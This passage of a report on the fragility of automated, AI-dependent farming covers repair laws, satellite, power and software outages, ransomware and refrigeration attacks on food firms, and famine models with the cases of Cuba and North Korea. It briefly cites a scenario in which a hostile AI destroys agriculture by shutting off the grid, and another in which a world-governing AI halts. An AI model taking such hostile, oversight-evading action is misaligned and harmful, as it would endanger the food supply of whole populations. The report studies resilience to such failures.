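Several American states have been trying to pass laws that impose similar duties. Such laws would cover other manufacturers and need not expire. Colorado passed the first one for farm equipment in 2023. In 2026, lawmakers in 16 states introduced repair bills, according to RFD-TV's *Deere & Co. Reaches $99 Million "Right to Repair" Settlement*. Many repair bills fail, and the Montana Farmers Union told News From The States that it had pushed for one in each of the state legislature's last three sessions. The European Union already requires tractor makers to give independent mechanics access to repair information.

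American copyright law also restricts owners who want to bypass a software lock themselves. Since 2015, an exemption has let them do so to repair a tractor, but it doesn't allow anyone to sell them a tool for bypassing the lock, so it helps few farmers except those who can write software.

### The makers' reasons

Manufacturers have some good reasons to restrict access, and the strongest is probably safety. A badly calibrated driverless machine could kill someone, and this risk will grow as more machines work alone. Deere says it wants customers to be able to make repairs "safely, efficiently and conveniently" (John Deere (2026)). But dealers' mechanics use the same functions, so safety is a better argument for training people and recording changes than for letting only dealers make them.

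The argument from emissions is also partly right. Some owners illegally disable their pollution controls to get more power or avoid expensive repairs. The settlement deals with this by letting people override an emissions shutdown only in connection with a repair.

Whether security justifies restricting repair tools is harder to settle. A tool that can rewrite a tractor's control units would be useful to an attacker, and locks also deter thieves. Giving the tool to fewer people makes it less likely to leak, but it also means fewer people can restart the machines after a failure. A sensible compromise might be to let anyone repair the machine in front of them while tightly controlling changes that someone could send to thousands of machines at once.

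Repair may also come to depend on AI. Deere added an AI chatbot to its customer repair tool in July 2025 to help with diagnosis, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere to pay $99m in right-to-repair settlement, amid ongoing FTC litigation* (2026). A chatbot could greatly help a farmer who has no mechanic nearby. But it could also take over the fault-finding that teaches beginners most, and it might be unavailable during the same stoppage that makes fault-finding urgent.

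### Few suppliers, and what happens when one closes

Deere, CNH and AGCO make most of the large tractors and combines sold in North America. Increasing returns help explain why there are so few big manufacturers. A company with more customers can support more dealers, and farmers want a dealer nearby when a combine breaks down during harvest. Autonomy could concentrate the industry further, because a driverless system is expensive to develop and improves with data from more fields.

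Counting brands makes the market look more varied than it is. Rival tractors may contain engines, chips or positioning equipment from the same company, and in future they may run on the same AI model. A shared supplier can also limit repairs. Under the Deere settlement, Deere must make its best efforts to get the secret engine supplier's permission to release those functions, but it can't release them without that permission, even for its own-brand machines.

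Small companies are more likely to close, as Abundant Robotics and Small Robot Company already have. A simple machine may run for years after its maker closes. An autonomous one may need the maker's servers to log in, download a map or renew a subscription, so it could become useless even though its motor and wheels still work.

When the Dutch electric bicycle maker VanMoof went bankrupt in 2023, many owners feared losing access to their bikes if its servers went offline, because the bikes used digital keys that owners got through the company's app. A rival, Cowboy, quickly released an app that let them save their keys. Farmers might get similar help if one robot maker failed in an ordinary year, and they could also hire a contractor or buy another brand. Such help would be much less likely if a dominant supplier failed, or if rivals' engineers were dealing with the same stoppage.

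A big manufacturer in trouble would more likely find a buyer than disappear. The Deere order would bind a successor, so farmers would keep their access to the tools. If Deere dissolved instead, it would have to give the government at least 30 days' notice, but the order does not require Deere to leave behind its source code or a working copy of its servers. An organised farmer could download his manuals in a month, but nobody could rebuild the software his tractor needs in that time.

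## What could stop automated food production?

A bad software update, a lost satellite signal, a power cut, a cyberattack, a war or a faulty AI could each stop automated food production. Several of these have already stopped parts of the food system, mostly for between a few hours and three weeks. None of these stoppages caused a famine, because other farms, factories and shops kept working while people made repairs. The most likely causes of a much longer and wider stoppage are a war, a very long power failure, or a fault in an AI that most farms share.

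The damage depends mostly on how many machines share whatever failed and how long it takes to fix. The estimates below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Cause | How far it could spread | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault or bad update | Every machine running that software, in any country | Hours to weeks, depending on whether someone has to visit each machine |
| Loss of satellite signals | Part of a continent if one satellite fails, much of the world in a solar storm | Hours to days, or years if satellites are destroyed |
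| Power failure | A region or several countries | Usually hours or days, but months if the grid is badly damaged |
| Cyberattack | Every company using the same vulnerable product | Hours to weeks, with a risk of repeat attacks |
| War or sanctions | One country or a group of them | Years |
| Faulty or withdrawn AI | Every farm using that model | Days for advice, possibly a season or more for driverless machines |

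### Why backups fail together

If a farm has three guidance systems that fail independently, each with a 1% chance of failing during planting, the chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The chance is higher if the systems rely on the same satellite, chip or AI model, as even systems from different brands may, because one fault could then stop all three.

Safety engineers have a simple way to allow for this, which they developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s. They estimate β, the share of failures that come from a common cause and so stop every system together. If p is the chance that any one system fails, the chance that all n of them fail is roughly

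P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared failure. The second is the chance that every system happens to fail for its own reasons. With p = 0.01, β = 0.1 and n = 3, this gives

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001 + 0.0000007

or about one in a thousand. Total failure is about a thousand times likelier than it would be with independent systems, even though nine in ten failures still have separate causes.

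Buying more backups of the same kind barely helps. With ten systems instead of three, the chance is still about one in a thousand, because the first term doesn't depend on n. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the chance to about one in ten thousand. A farm that already has two satellite receivers would gain more from a planter that works without satellites than from a third receiver.

These numbers are illustrative, and measuring β for farm machinery would be hard because widespread failures are rare. The formula also assumes that a shared cause stops every system, but in practice it often stops only some.

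### Farms that use the same AI

In 2022, Asaf Tzachor of the University of Cambridge and four co-authors analysed what could go wrong with AI in farming. They looked at the data AI learns from, the goals developers give it, and its use on a very large scale.

Farming data are often hard to find and combine, because research institutes don't use common formats. Research has also concentrated on wheat, rice and corn, and has neglected crops that matter more to the poorest farmers, such as cassava and sorghum. Data on traditional methods, such as growing several crops together among trees, are sparse too. Tzachor and his co-authors expect AI trained on such data to give some farmers poor advice, which would make them distrust it and could eventually threaten food security.

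An AI that maximises yield could do harm even while it works as intended. Earlier technologies raised yields but also polluted land and water and created new pest problems, and AI could increase both the yields and the damage. Small farmers might miss out on the benefits, or come to depend on proprietary systems they don't fully understand. None of this would stop production suddenly, but damaged soil and new pests would make it harder for people to take over if the machines stopped.

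Using automated systems on a large scale could cause a sudden failure. If the same algorithms watered, fertilised and inspected a single variety of wheat across a whole region, a model error or a badly calibrated sensor could lead them to over-fertilise the entire crop, damaging the soil and ruining the harvest. Tzachor and his co-authors also worry about "flash crashes", like those in financial markets, in which automated systems react to one another faster than people can step in.

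One analysis warns that commercial farms may come to rely on a few machine-learning platforms, and gives TensorFlow and PyTorch as examples. These are not very good examples, because both are free toolkits that developers can run on their own computers, so nobody could switch them off for everyone. A hidden bug in them could still spread widely. A manufacturer's update server, or an AI model that farms reach over the internet, is a more likely single point of failure. The analysis is mostly about what could happen, and the two attacks on food companies it cites, both from 2021, did not involve farm AI.

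### Satellites

A satellite fault stopped tractors in Australia and New Zealand in April 2023, during sowing in eastern Australia, according to the Sydney Morning Herald's *Farmers ‘crippled’ by satellite failure as GPS-guided tractors grind to a halt* (2023). Many tractors in eastern Australia steer to within two centimetres, which ordinary GPS can't do without a correction signal. The communications satellite that sent this signal to farms, Inmarsat I-4 F1, partly lost power on 17 April, though GPS itself kept working.

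The outage lasted 45 hours, and The Land's *Inmarsat satellite failure* describes how farmers coped. Some had their own base stations, which supply corrections without the satellite, and carried on as normal. Others switched to less accurate positioning, followed permanent wheel tracks or steered by hand. But on some machines the same signal also controlled how much seed and fertiliser came out, so knowing how to drive the tractor didn't help. Tim Neale, who runs the farm data company DataFarming, said, "You could have driven straight, but no seed or fertiliser was coming out."

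Eastern Australia had a spare satellite until 2020, when Inmarsat retired one of the three covering the country. The pandemic delayed parts for the planned replacement, which was in orbit but not yet in service when the old satellite failed. The Australian and New Zealand governments' positioning service could not serve as a backup because it was out for five days, according to Space & Defense's *SouthPAN Outage Highlights Need for Redundancy Services*.

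A solar storm can disrupt every satellite positioning system at once, because it disturbs the upper atmosphere that all their signals pass through. One did so on 10 May 2024, while American farmers were planting. About 70% of planted acres in the United States rely on GPS in some way (Griffin, 2024, *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?*). Planters used to have metal arms that marked the next row in the soil, but GPS let manufacturers build wider planters without them. A farmer with a newer planter may therefore have had to wait for the signal to return.

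A delay of a few hours costs a farm fairly little, but longer delays cost far more. In an older model of a Midwestern farm that Griffin cites, losing half a day of good planting weather in late April cost $2,684. By his figures, an acre of Illinois corn planted on 31 May instead of 10 May would bring in about $90 less. In 2010 he estimated that a regional GPS outage would cost nearly $500 million, and farms have adopted much more GPS guidance since then.

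Griffin expects outages from solar storms to last hours rather than a season. Developers are also working on machines that steer by camera and would not need satellites in the field, though these machines might share other weaknesses, such as reliance on the same vision software.

### Power cuts and bad updates

Power cuts can spread across borders but rarely last long. On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power around midday, and most people had it back by the next morning. Restoring power takes much longer when the grid itself is damaged. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, it took about eleven months to reconnect almost everyone. A farm with a diesel generator can keep milking through a brief power cut, but in a longer one it may run out of fuel, because fuel pumps need electricity too, as do cold stores and mobile phone masts.

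A faulty software update can spread even faster than a power cut. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The company withdrew it within about an hour and a half, but many of the computers could no longer start properly to receive the correction. Technicians had to repair these one at a time, and the airline Delta was still cancelling flights days later.

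After a faulty software update, tractors would probably take longer to repair than office computers because they are spread over large areas, there are few mechanics, and some repairs need the manufacturer's software. Manufacturers can greatly reduce the risk by sending each update to a small number of machines first. This works for faults that appear immediately, but not for one that appears only at harvest, when every machine may already have the update.

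### Attacks on processors and distributors

Most of the serious cyberattacks on food companies have hit processing and distribution rather than farms. In May 2021, ransomware, which locks a company's computers until it pays, shut down North American and Australian plants owned by JBS, the world's largest meat processor. According to SciTechDaily, the plants still had animals, staff and working buildings. Some Australian farmers overrode the systems. JBS paid $11 million, reopened within days and said it had lost less than a day's production. Later that year, a similar attack hit NEW Cooperative, an Iowa business that supplies feed grain for 11 million animals. The cooperative found other ways to take in grain and send out feed.

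The attack on United Natural Foods (UNFI), the main wholesaler for Whole Foods, caused a longer disruption. UNFI shut down its computer network in June 2025 and needed about three weeks to restore its main systems. It still had food and used manual workarounds to ship some orders, but this was slow, and shelves went empty in some shops. The company estimated that it lost $350–400 million in sales.

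SciTechDaily argues that this sort of workaround is disappearing. Companies see manual procedures as a cost and gradually abandon them. They also stop training staff to override systems they never expect to fail. Digital records can stop matching the real stock within days, and after about 72 hours people have to step in, often without paper forms or training in how to use them. The argument is plausible, but it includes few figures, so it is hard to tell how many companies are in this position.

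In July 2026, ransomware stopped production at four American plants that make Fairlife milk, a Coca-Cola brand. Most production had resumed ten days after the attack (Eastlake, 2026, *Coca-Cola’s Fairlife resumes operations after attack*). Coca-Cola said the supply in shops was "largely unimpacted" (Wenk, 2026, *Coca-Cola resumes ‘majority’ of Fairlife U.S. production after cyberattack*). Fairlife's filtered milk keeps for weeks, which probably helped. A shutdown of plants that handle ordinary fresh milk would empty shelves sooner.

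### The supermarket freezers

An attack in France on the night of 11 October 2026 showed that one weak product could disrupt many competing companies at once. Attackers took control of refrigeration systems in supermarkets across the country and warmed them up. Fridges at about 150 shops in the Intermarché group reached 50°C and stayed hot for six hours, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Fires started, food spoiled after hackers heat supermarket fridges in France*. *Danfoss moves to mitigate cyberattack* (Everitt, 2026) says reports suggested that the attack hit around 500 shops and ruined food worth millions of euros. The French government counted 700 shops.

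The supermarkets belonged to rival chains, but many of them used controllers from the Danish company Danfoss. Danfoss said that most of the affected controllers were either old models that no longer received security updates or newer ones that nobody had updated. At least two of the shops used another brand, according to *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026), so buying from a different company did not guarantee safety.

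Three weeks later, a second wave hit shops in at least eight other countries. AFP's *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe* (2026) quotes the Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel, which had started securing its customers' systems after the French attack but had not finished when the second wave came. About 10% of the systems were still not secure, and some of those were in shops that the attackers reached.

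The second wave of attacks affected only a small share of shops, including about 15 of Carrefour's 700 in Belgium and six of Coop's roughly 800 in Sweden. In Ireland, the owner of 13 affected SuperValu shops had fixed the problem by the same afternoon, and an Estonian company dealt with its attack within minutes, according to AP (2026). Delhaize's distribution centres worked normally, so the chain could restock its shops.

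Manual override worked here because the machines were simple. Staff could unplug a freezer, and a refrigeration engineer could get it running again without the remote connection. That saved the freezers but not the food that had already thawed. Fridges run by a remote AI, with no local controls, would have been much harder to restart.

The weakness also extended beyond shops. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) also reports tampering with cold-storage equipment at three sites of the French national blood service and attempted attacks on British meat plants. Inklebarger's *It's time to get serious about cyber security* (2026) reports that in November, American agencies urged food companies, hospitals and transport firms to secure their refrigeration.

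### War and sanctions

War and sanctions can last for years, and engineers can't end them. They can also lead a company or government to disable farm machinery through the manufacturer's remote access. In 2022, Russian troops took about $5 million worth of machinery from a Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they reportedly found that it had been locked remotely. The lock did what an owner would want after a theft, but the same technique could disable a whole country's tractors.

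Russian farmers brought in a record wheat crop in 2022, even though Deere and other Western manufacturers stopped shipping machines to Russia that year. The farmers already had tractors that a person could drive, and parts kept arriving through other countries. Sanctions wear down mechanised farming slowly, as machines break, but they could stop autonomous machines on the first day if those machines needed a foreign server to start each morning.

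### A faulty or withdrawn AI

A fault in an AI model could affect every farm that uses it, and backup copies would not help because they would have the same fault. Turchin and Denkenberger describe the extreme case, in which an AI that governs the world halts. A more likely case is that a company withdraws a model after finding a dangerous flaw in it, or that a government orders the company to withdraw it.

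Replacing a withdrawn AI model would take longer for some jobs than for others. A farmer who uses AI for advice could switch to a rival model within days. A driverless combine needs a model that works with its particular sensors and brakes, and someone has to test them together before the machine runs near people. If replacing the model took three months and it was withdrawn in August, the farm would miss the harvest.

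Some faults could do more damage because the machines keep running. Somebody will check a planter that halts, but if it sets every seed a little too deep, the farmer may not find out until the crop comes up badly, when it may be too late to replant. People with farming experience are more likely to notice such a fault early, so losing their skills would make it more dangerous.

No failure of farm AI has yet caused a widespread stoppage, but that is weak evidence of safety because so few farms depend on it.

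### From days to months

The incidents since 2021 are good evidence that a problem with a shared part can stop many separate businesses at once, including competitors. They are much weaker evidence of how often a long, wide stoppage might happen. Farmers have used satellite guidance for about thirty years without one. If the risk had been constant, that record would rule out a yearly chance above about 10% (with 95% confidence), but it would be too short to tell a 5% chance from a 0.1% chance. The risk has probably not been constant, since farms rely on software far more than they did in the 1990s.

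The ways people coped would also work less well in a longer or more widespread stoppage. Gladigau, an Australian grower, told Stock Journal's *Wake up call in GPS outage* that a couple of days without the signal had not been too much trouble, but that weeks could be. Fairlife's customers could buy stock already in the shops, but that would eventually run out. People near a supermarket with warm freezers could go to another one, unless the whole region had the same problem. Companies could call in specialists from elsewhere, who would be busy if every company needed them.

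The people who took over in these cases had usually done the work before. Many Australian farmers learned to drive a straight line before they had autosteer, and some said so online during the 2023 outage. The outage is therefore encouraging about farmers who have used automation for only part of their careers, but it provides little evidence about people who have never farmed without it.

Short stoppages can make longer ones less likely by exposing weaknesses while they are still easy to fix. After the 2023 outage, Australian farmers learned they had been relying on a single satellite, and that a spare was on its way. But quick recoveries make backups look unnecessary. A few weeks after the outage, a Deere manager advised growers not to spend tens of thousands of dollars on backup equipment, because the extra satellite would soon be working. That is probably sound advice for a grower who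 expects another 45-hour outage, but it would leave the same grower with little to fall back on if the satellites were unavailable for a whole planting season.

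## How many people could be fed if the machines stopped?

If farms lost their AI but kept fuel, fertiliser and tractors that people can drive, the world could probably still grow enough food for everyone. If they lost electricity and industry too, harvests might fall by about half. That could still be roughly enough in total, but only if people ate the crops that now go to animals and fuel, wasted much less, and shared food across borders. Two countries lost much of their fuel in the 1990s, and their experience is mixed evidence on whether people would make these changes.

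The published models all cover a worse case, usually a power grid wrecked by a solar storm, nuclear weapons or a cyberattack. They need some adjusting to fit a stoppage in which only the AI fails.

### What would fail first

*Eight ways to feed ourselves if rogue AI destroys modern agriculture* (Pearce, 2026) describes how farming would break down if a hostile AI shut off the electricity grid for a long time. Pearce is an engineer at Western University in Canada, and The Conversation first published his article on 7 October 2026. A Danish reprint, Økologisk Nu's *Here are eight ways we can feed ourselves if hostile AI destroys* (2026), includes his full sequence.

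Pigs and chickens would be among the first losses. Many live in closed sheds with electric fans, and in hot weather they would start dying within hours of the fans stopping. Automatic feeding and watering would stop as well.

Without electric fuel pumps, tractors would run out of fuel within days or weeks, depending on how much each farm had stored, but diesel would remain in depots. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) puts the world's above-ground diesel stocks at the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of oil, while farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Those stocks could therefore run farm machines for about a year, if people could get the diesel out of the depots and almost nobody else used it.

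Milk, meat and vegetables would spoil within days without refrigeration. Pumped irrigation would fail. Grain harvested damp would go mouldy without electric dryers, and toxins from some moulds would ruin stored grain. Mills, slaughterhouses and packing plants would stop, so a region could have plenty of wheat and cattle but little flour or meat. Losing the mills would matter less than losing the slaughterhouses, because people can boil whole grain. Electronic payments and railway signals would also fail, and Pearce expects national food markets to shrink into local ones.

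People would then live on stored food. Moersdorf and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's food reserves typically last four to seven months. In the 2016 conference paper *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues estimate about four months, made up of three months of grain and one month of food in homes, shops and warehouses. Four months of food would cover a one-third shortfall for a year.

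By the next planting, farms would be short of nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make from natural gas and air. Pearce expects yields to fall by 30–50% as the soil loses nutrients. Farmers who planted seed saved from hybrid crops would lose some additional yield.

If only the AI failed, the effects would come in a different order. Fans, pumps and freezers would still have power and could keep running if they had simple local controls. Shortages would probably start in distribution, where lorries already wait for a computer's approval, and in daily jobs such as milking. Crops would not suffer until the next planting, spraying or harvest was due.

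### Pearce's eight responses

Four of Pearce's responses would save food that already exists. People would stop feeding edible crops to livestock, stop making biofuel, ban alcohol production and waste less. He considers the first of these the quickest source of calories, available from the day the power fails.

The other four produce more food but take longer:

- Farmers plant many more legumes, such as beans and peas, because bacteria in the roots take nitrogen from the air and partly replace the missing fertiliser.
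- People turn straw and stalks into food, either by feeding them to animals or by growing mushrooms and microbes on them.
- Fishing boats go back to sails.
- Households dig up their lawns and grow crops such as soybeans.

Most of these are sensible, but one number looks wrong. According to Økologisk Nu, Pearce says the crops that Americans turn into alcohol could feed 425 million people a year. Feeding that many people would take about 90 million tonnes of grain, and American brewers and distillers use only a small fraction of that. The figure makes more sense if it includes corn for fuel ethanol, but then it overlaps with the saving from biofuel.

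Pearce also says farming with hand tools and animals could support only a fraction of today's population. He intends his list to close that gap, and in a paper he co-wrote ten years earlier, he tried to work out whether it could.

### Feeding everyone without industry

Cole and colleagues assume that no electrical machine works, that nobody repairs industry, and that yields return to pre-industrial levels. Japanese rice in 1870 yielded about 40% less than the world average in 2000, and American wheat in 1860 yielded about 70% less. From these two figures, they estimate that yields would fall 60% from current levels.

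This is weak evidence for such an important number. American farmers in 1860 had plenty of cheap land and little reason to get the most out of each acre. Modern farmers also know more than they did about what fertiliser does and how to control pests without chemicals. Cole and colleagues cite some studies finding that organic farms yield only about 25% less than conventional ones, though organic farms still have tractors and can bring in nutrients from elsewhere. On the other hand, most of the people who would have to farm by hand have never done it and aren't used to physical work, and someone would have to make the tools.

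They find that farming at this level would meet 115% of human needs if people ate nearly all the edible crops themselves and halved the current waste of 35%. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The world produces about 3.8 billion tonnes of food a year, measured as dry carbohydrate. For the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, that is about 5,600 kilocalories (kcal) each per day, more than two and a half times what they need. Much of it goes to animals, fuel and waste.
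2. Current productivity is about 2.3 times the pre-industrial level, according to the paper's table, so the loss of industry leaves about 2,400 kcal.
3. People need about 2,100 kcal, so there is some to spare.

But the 2,400 kcal figure doesn't seem to account for waste. If waste were half its current level, people would eat about 2,000 kcal each, slightly less than they need. The result is closer to "roughly enough" than to a 15% surplus.

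By the same numbers, the world's harvest could fall by roughly 55% before there was too little food for everyone, if people halved their waste and ate all the edible crops. If waste stayed at 35%, the harvest could fall by about 43%. Population and grain harvests have both grown by somewhat more than a tenth since 2016, so these estimates should still be about right.

Cole and colleagues also count draught animals. The world has about 1.4 billion cattle, or one for every 1.2 hectares of cropland, while a pre-industrial farm needed about one animal for every 7.4 hectares. There are more than enough cattle, but a dairy cow that has never been trained to pull a plough would be of little use that spring.

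Food would also be in the wrong places. They estimate that Europe and Africa would have 440 million more people than they could feed, and propose moving these people to North America and Oceania in sailing ships that would carry grain on the way back. They consider only whether this is technically possible and leave the politics for later. They also think other food sources would probably make moving people between continents unnecessary.

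### Yields by crop and region

Moersdorf and colleagues replaced the single figure of 60% with a statistical model. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and looked at how yields vary with what farmers use. For each crop, they fitted an equation of this form:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁ × nitrogen + β₂ × pesticides + β₃ × irrigation + β₄ × machinery + climate and soil terms

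Each β measures the effect of one input when the others stay the same. Because the left side is a logarithm, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation and losing machinery each cut the yield by 30%, losing both leaves 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the original yield.

They then changed the inputs to match a worldwide loss of electricity. In the first year, farms have diesel and machines but no pumped irrigation and only about 12% of the usual nitrogen fertiliser. From the second year, they have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticides, apart from the manure of the cattle that pull the ploughs. The predicted falls in yield are:

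| Crop | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

These four crops supply 57% of the calories people eat. Soybeans do well in the first year because they get their nitrogen from the air, but they do badly later because the loss of machinery affects them most.

The two papers agree fairly well about Africa and disagree sharply about Europe:

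| Continent | Fall in yield (Cole and colleagues) | Fall in yield (Moersdorf and colleagues) | Food per person per day (Cole and colleagues) | Stored food (Cole and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 58% | 48% | 5,500 kcal | 9.7 months |
| South America | 50% | 44% | 3,300 kcal | 5.0 months |
| Europe | 86% | 44% | 1,300 kcal | 6.9 months |
| Asia | 50% | 32%* | 2,200 kcal | 3.4 months |
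| Oceania | 58% | 48% | 7,400 kcal | 13.2 months |
| Africa | 23% | 26%* | 1,800 kcal | 1.7 months |

*Average of the first and later years. The other figures from Moersdorf and colleagues are for later years.

Cole and colleagues estimate such a large fall for Europe because they apply the history of European wheat to everything the continent grows. If yields fell by 44% instead, Europe would have about 5,000 kcal per person and would not need to send 280 million people overseas. But Moersdorf and colleagues also predict losses of up to 75% in parts of Central Europe, and they think their averages are too optimistic. They had no good data on seed, crop varieties or farmers' knowledge, and most of what they left out would increase the losses.

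Their method has other weaknesses. It compares places that use machines with places that don't, and those places differ in many other ways, such as wealth and seed quality. It also finds that rice farms would do better without pesticides, probably because of a fault in the data. Denkenberger co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent checks on each other.

In both papers, losing machinery lowers the yield of each hectare, but no land goes unplanted for lack of workers. This second assumption is the most important one for an AI stoppage.

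### If fuel and simple machines remained

The first-year figures give some idea of how much working machines add to the harvest. The first-year harvest is larger than in later years by about 47% for soybeans, 35% for corn, 21% for wheat and 5% for rice. Some of this difference comes from leftover fertiliser and pesticides, but soybeans need no nitrogen fertiliser, so most of their gain probably comes from machinery.

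If only the AI failed, factories could go on making fertiliser and pumps could go on irrigating. The harvest would then depend mainly on how much land people managed to work:

harvest = share of land worked × yield on that land

If most tractors still have a seat and a steering wheel, people might work 90% of the land and get yields 5% below normal because they are out of practice. The harvest would be about 86% of normal (0.9 × 0.95). This would raise prices and cause serious hunger among the poor, even though there would be enough food for everyone.

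Now suppose that most machines have no controls for a driver. If people could work only half the land, with yields 10% below normal, they would harvest 45% of a normal crop. That is worse than anything Moersdorf and colleagues predict for a whole crop after the loss of all electricity, because their model assumes that someone finds a way to plant every field. (The shares in these two examples are guesses.)

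Small farms would limit the loss, since they grow roughly 35% of the world's food and most of them could keep producing. If harvests on all other farms fell to 45% of normal, the world would have about 64% of its usual crop. That would still be enough to feed everyone, provided that rich countries stopped feeding grain to animals and let enough of it reach importing countries.

### How many workers it would take

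Old American figures show how much labour farming takes with different tools. Olmstead's chapter *Agriculture*, in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, lists the hours it took to grow an acre of wheat yielding 20 bushels, drawing partly on a US Department of Agriculture bulletin. Farm Equipment's *Productivity of agriculture has continuously improved* (2014) gives a later figure, for 1975.

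A hundred bushels of wheat weigh about 2.7 tonnes, enough to feed roughly ten people for a year after allowing for seed and waste. Feeding 100 million people on wheat alone would therefore take a billion bushels a year. The last column below is based on each worker being able to spend 500 hours a year on the crop, because ploughing, sowing and reaping must each happen within a few weeks.

| Method | Hours per 100 bushels | Workers needed to feed 100 million people |
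|---|---|---|
| Walking plough, sickle and flail (1820) | 250–300 | 5–6 million |
| Horse-drawn machines (1890) | 40–50 | 800,000–1 million |
| Early tractors and combines (1930) | 15–20 | 300,000–400,000 |
| Larger tractors and combines (1975) | 3.75 | 75,000 |

Feeding the 340 million people in the United States by the oldest method would take 17–20 million workers, or more than a tenth of the workforce. That method relied on animals to pull the plough, and people with only spades and hoes would need far more time.

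Growing the grain would take about 1.2 million workers with the tools of 1930, or about 250,000 with those of 1975. Around three million Americans still farm, so the country would have enough people for a while. It also has about two million heavy-lorry drivers who could learn to steer a tractor fairly quickly, unless lorries have become driverless by then. There would be a much greater shortage of tractors that people can drive, and of people who could teach the drivers when and how to plant.

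These numbers are minimums because they leave out vegetables, animals and their feed, tools, milling and transport. In 1820, 72% of American workers were in farming, rather than a tenth, partly because they also grew cotton and fodder and cleared new land. A country that went back to hand tools would need somewhere between a tenth and 72% of its workers in farming.

The number of people who could be fed also depends on yields. *Grain Production, 1840—60 and 1900—10* explains that ploughing, sowing and harrowing an acre take about the same labour however much it produces. American wheat now yields about 50 bushels an acre. If fertiliser and good seed kept yields near that level, ploughing would take less than half as much labour per bushel as it did in 1820. Much of that advantage would disappear if fertiliser ran out.

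People have gone back to farming in a crisis before. Olmstead reports that about 750,000 more Americans moved to farms than left them between 1931 and 1933, during the Depression. But more than 30 million people already lived on farms then and could house and teach the newcomers, while by 2000 fewer than five million people lived on farms.

### Foods that don't need normal farming

Resilient foods could cover part of a shortfall. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2024) reviews the options for both a nuclear winter and a collapse of infrastructure.

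Seaweed is one of the most productive backup food sources. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, even in a nuclear winter, seaweed farms could grow the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months. People could eat only part of this because seaweed is high in iodine, and the rest would go to animal feed and biofuel. García Martínez and colleagues estimated in 2022 that protein-rich bacteria grown on natural gas could supply 7–11% of the world's protein needs in the first year, if builders worked on the factories around the clock.

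Both estimates assume working industry, so they are more useful for an AI stoppage than for a long power failure. Even so, the food would arrive late. If stocks last about four months and seaweed takes at least nine, people would need something else to eat in between. The factories would also need skilled staff, and automation might have left too few people with those skills.

Without industry, the options are simpler, such as extracting nutrients from leaves, which Moersdorf and colleagues mention. In *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled*, Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017) concluded that, given "minimal preparation", everyone could be fed even after the loss of both sunlight and industry, with food sources including fishing and hardy crops in the tropics. This conclusion is about what is physically possible, and it assumes that billions of people would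 learn unfamiliar methods and cooperate while hungry.

### Cuba

Cuba and North Korea both lost much of their fuel, fertiliser and spare parts when trade with the Soviet Union collapsed around 1990. They are the closest thing to a real test of these models, although neither country had lost its farmers.

Cuba's large state farms used Soviet tractors and large amounts of chemicals. It grew sugar for export and imported more than half its calories. Within about three years, its oil imports fell by roughly half and its fertiliser imports by about three-quarters. The sugar harvest also fell by about half.

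In a 2007 study of Cuban health, Manuel Franco and colleagues reported that the food available per person fell from 2,899 kcal a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993. In later work, they found that adults lost an average of 5.5 kg in the first half of the 1990s. That is surprisingly little for a drop of 1,000 kcal a day, especially as people were walking and cycling far more. Cubans probably wasted less food and found some that official figures missed. There was no mass starvation, but more than 50,000 people developed a nerve disease that damaged their eyesight or limbs, and doctors linked it partly to poor diet.

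Farmers replaced some tractors with oxen. Cuba had about 160,000 working oxen in 1990 and nearly 400,000 by the end of the decade. The government restricted their slaughter, set up workshops to make yokes and ploughs, and trained new drivers. Most of Cuba's mechanisation had happened since the 1960s, so many older farmers had worked with oxen when they were young and could teach others.

Cuba never learned to feed itself without oil, though enthusiasts sometimes say it did. It kept importing a large share of its food throughout, and tourism and money from relatives abroad contributed a good deal to its recovery in the mid-1990s. Oxen and city gardens helped the country get through the worst years but did not replace what it had lost.

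### North Korea

North Korea's farms depended on industry even more than Cuba's did. Less than a fifth of the country is arable, and the winters are cold, so the government had raised yields with large amounts of fertiliser and electrically pumped water. Soviet oil deliveries fell by about 90% in the early 1990s. Coal mines and power stations then produced less, and fertiliser factories ran short of energy and materials. By the late 1990s, farms were using less than a fifth as much fertiliser as in 1989, and most tractors were idle for lack of fuel, tyres and parts.

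UN estimates show that rice and corn yields fell by half or more, although the earlier official figures were probably too high. Floods in 1995 and 1996 and a drought in 1997 made things worse. In both 1996 and 1997 the country harvested less than three million tonnes of grain but needed nearly five million.

Nobody knows how many people died. The government admitted to about 220,000 deaths. Demographers Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek used census data to estimate 240,000–420,000 for 1993–2000. Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West had earlier estimated 600,000 to one million, and some aid groups and defectors put the figure between 2 million and 3.5 million. These estimates range from 1% to 17% of a population of about 21 million. The higher ones relied largely on interviews with refugees from the worst-hit provinces, and the later census doesn't support them.

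North Korea's yields fell at least as far as Moersdorf and colleagues predict for a complete loss of industry, even though the country still had some fuel and fertiliser. The floods and the inflated earlier figures explain part of the fall, but there is still reason to suspect that the model overestimates yields in places that depend heavily on fertiliser and pumps.

### Why one country starved

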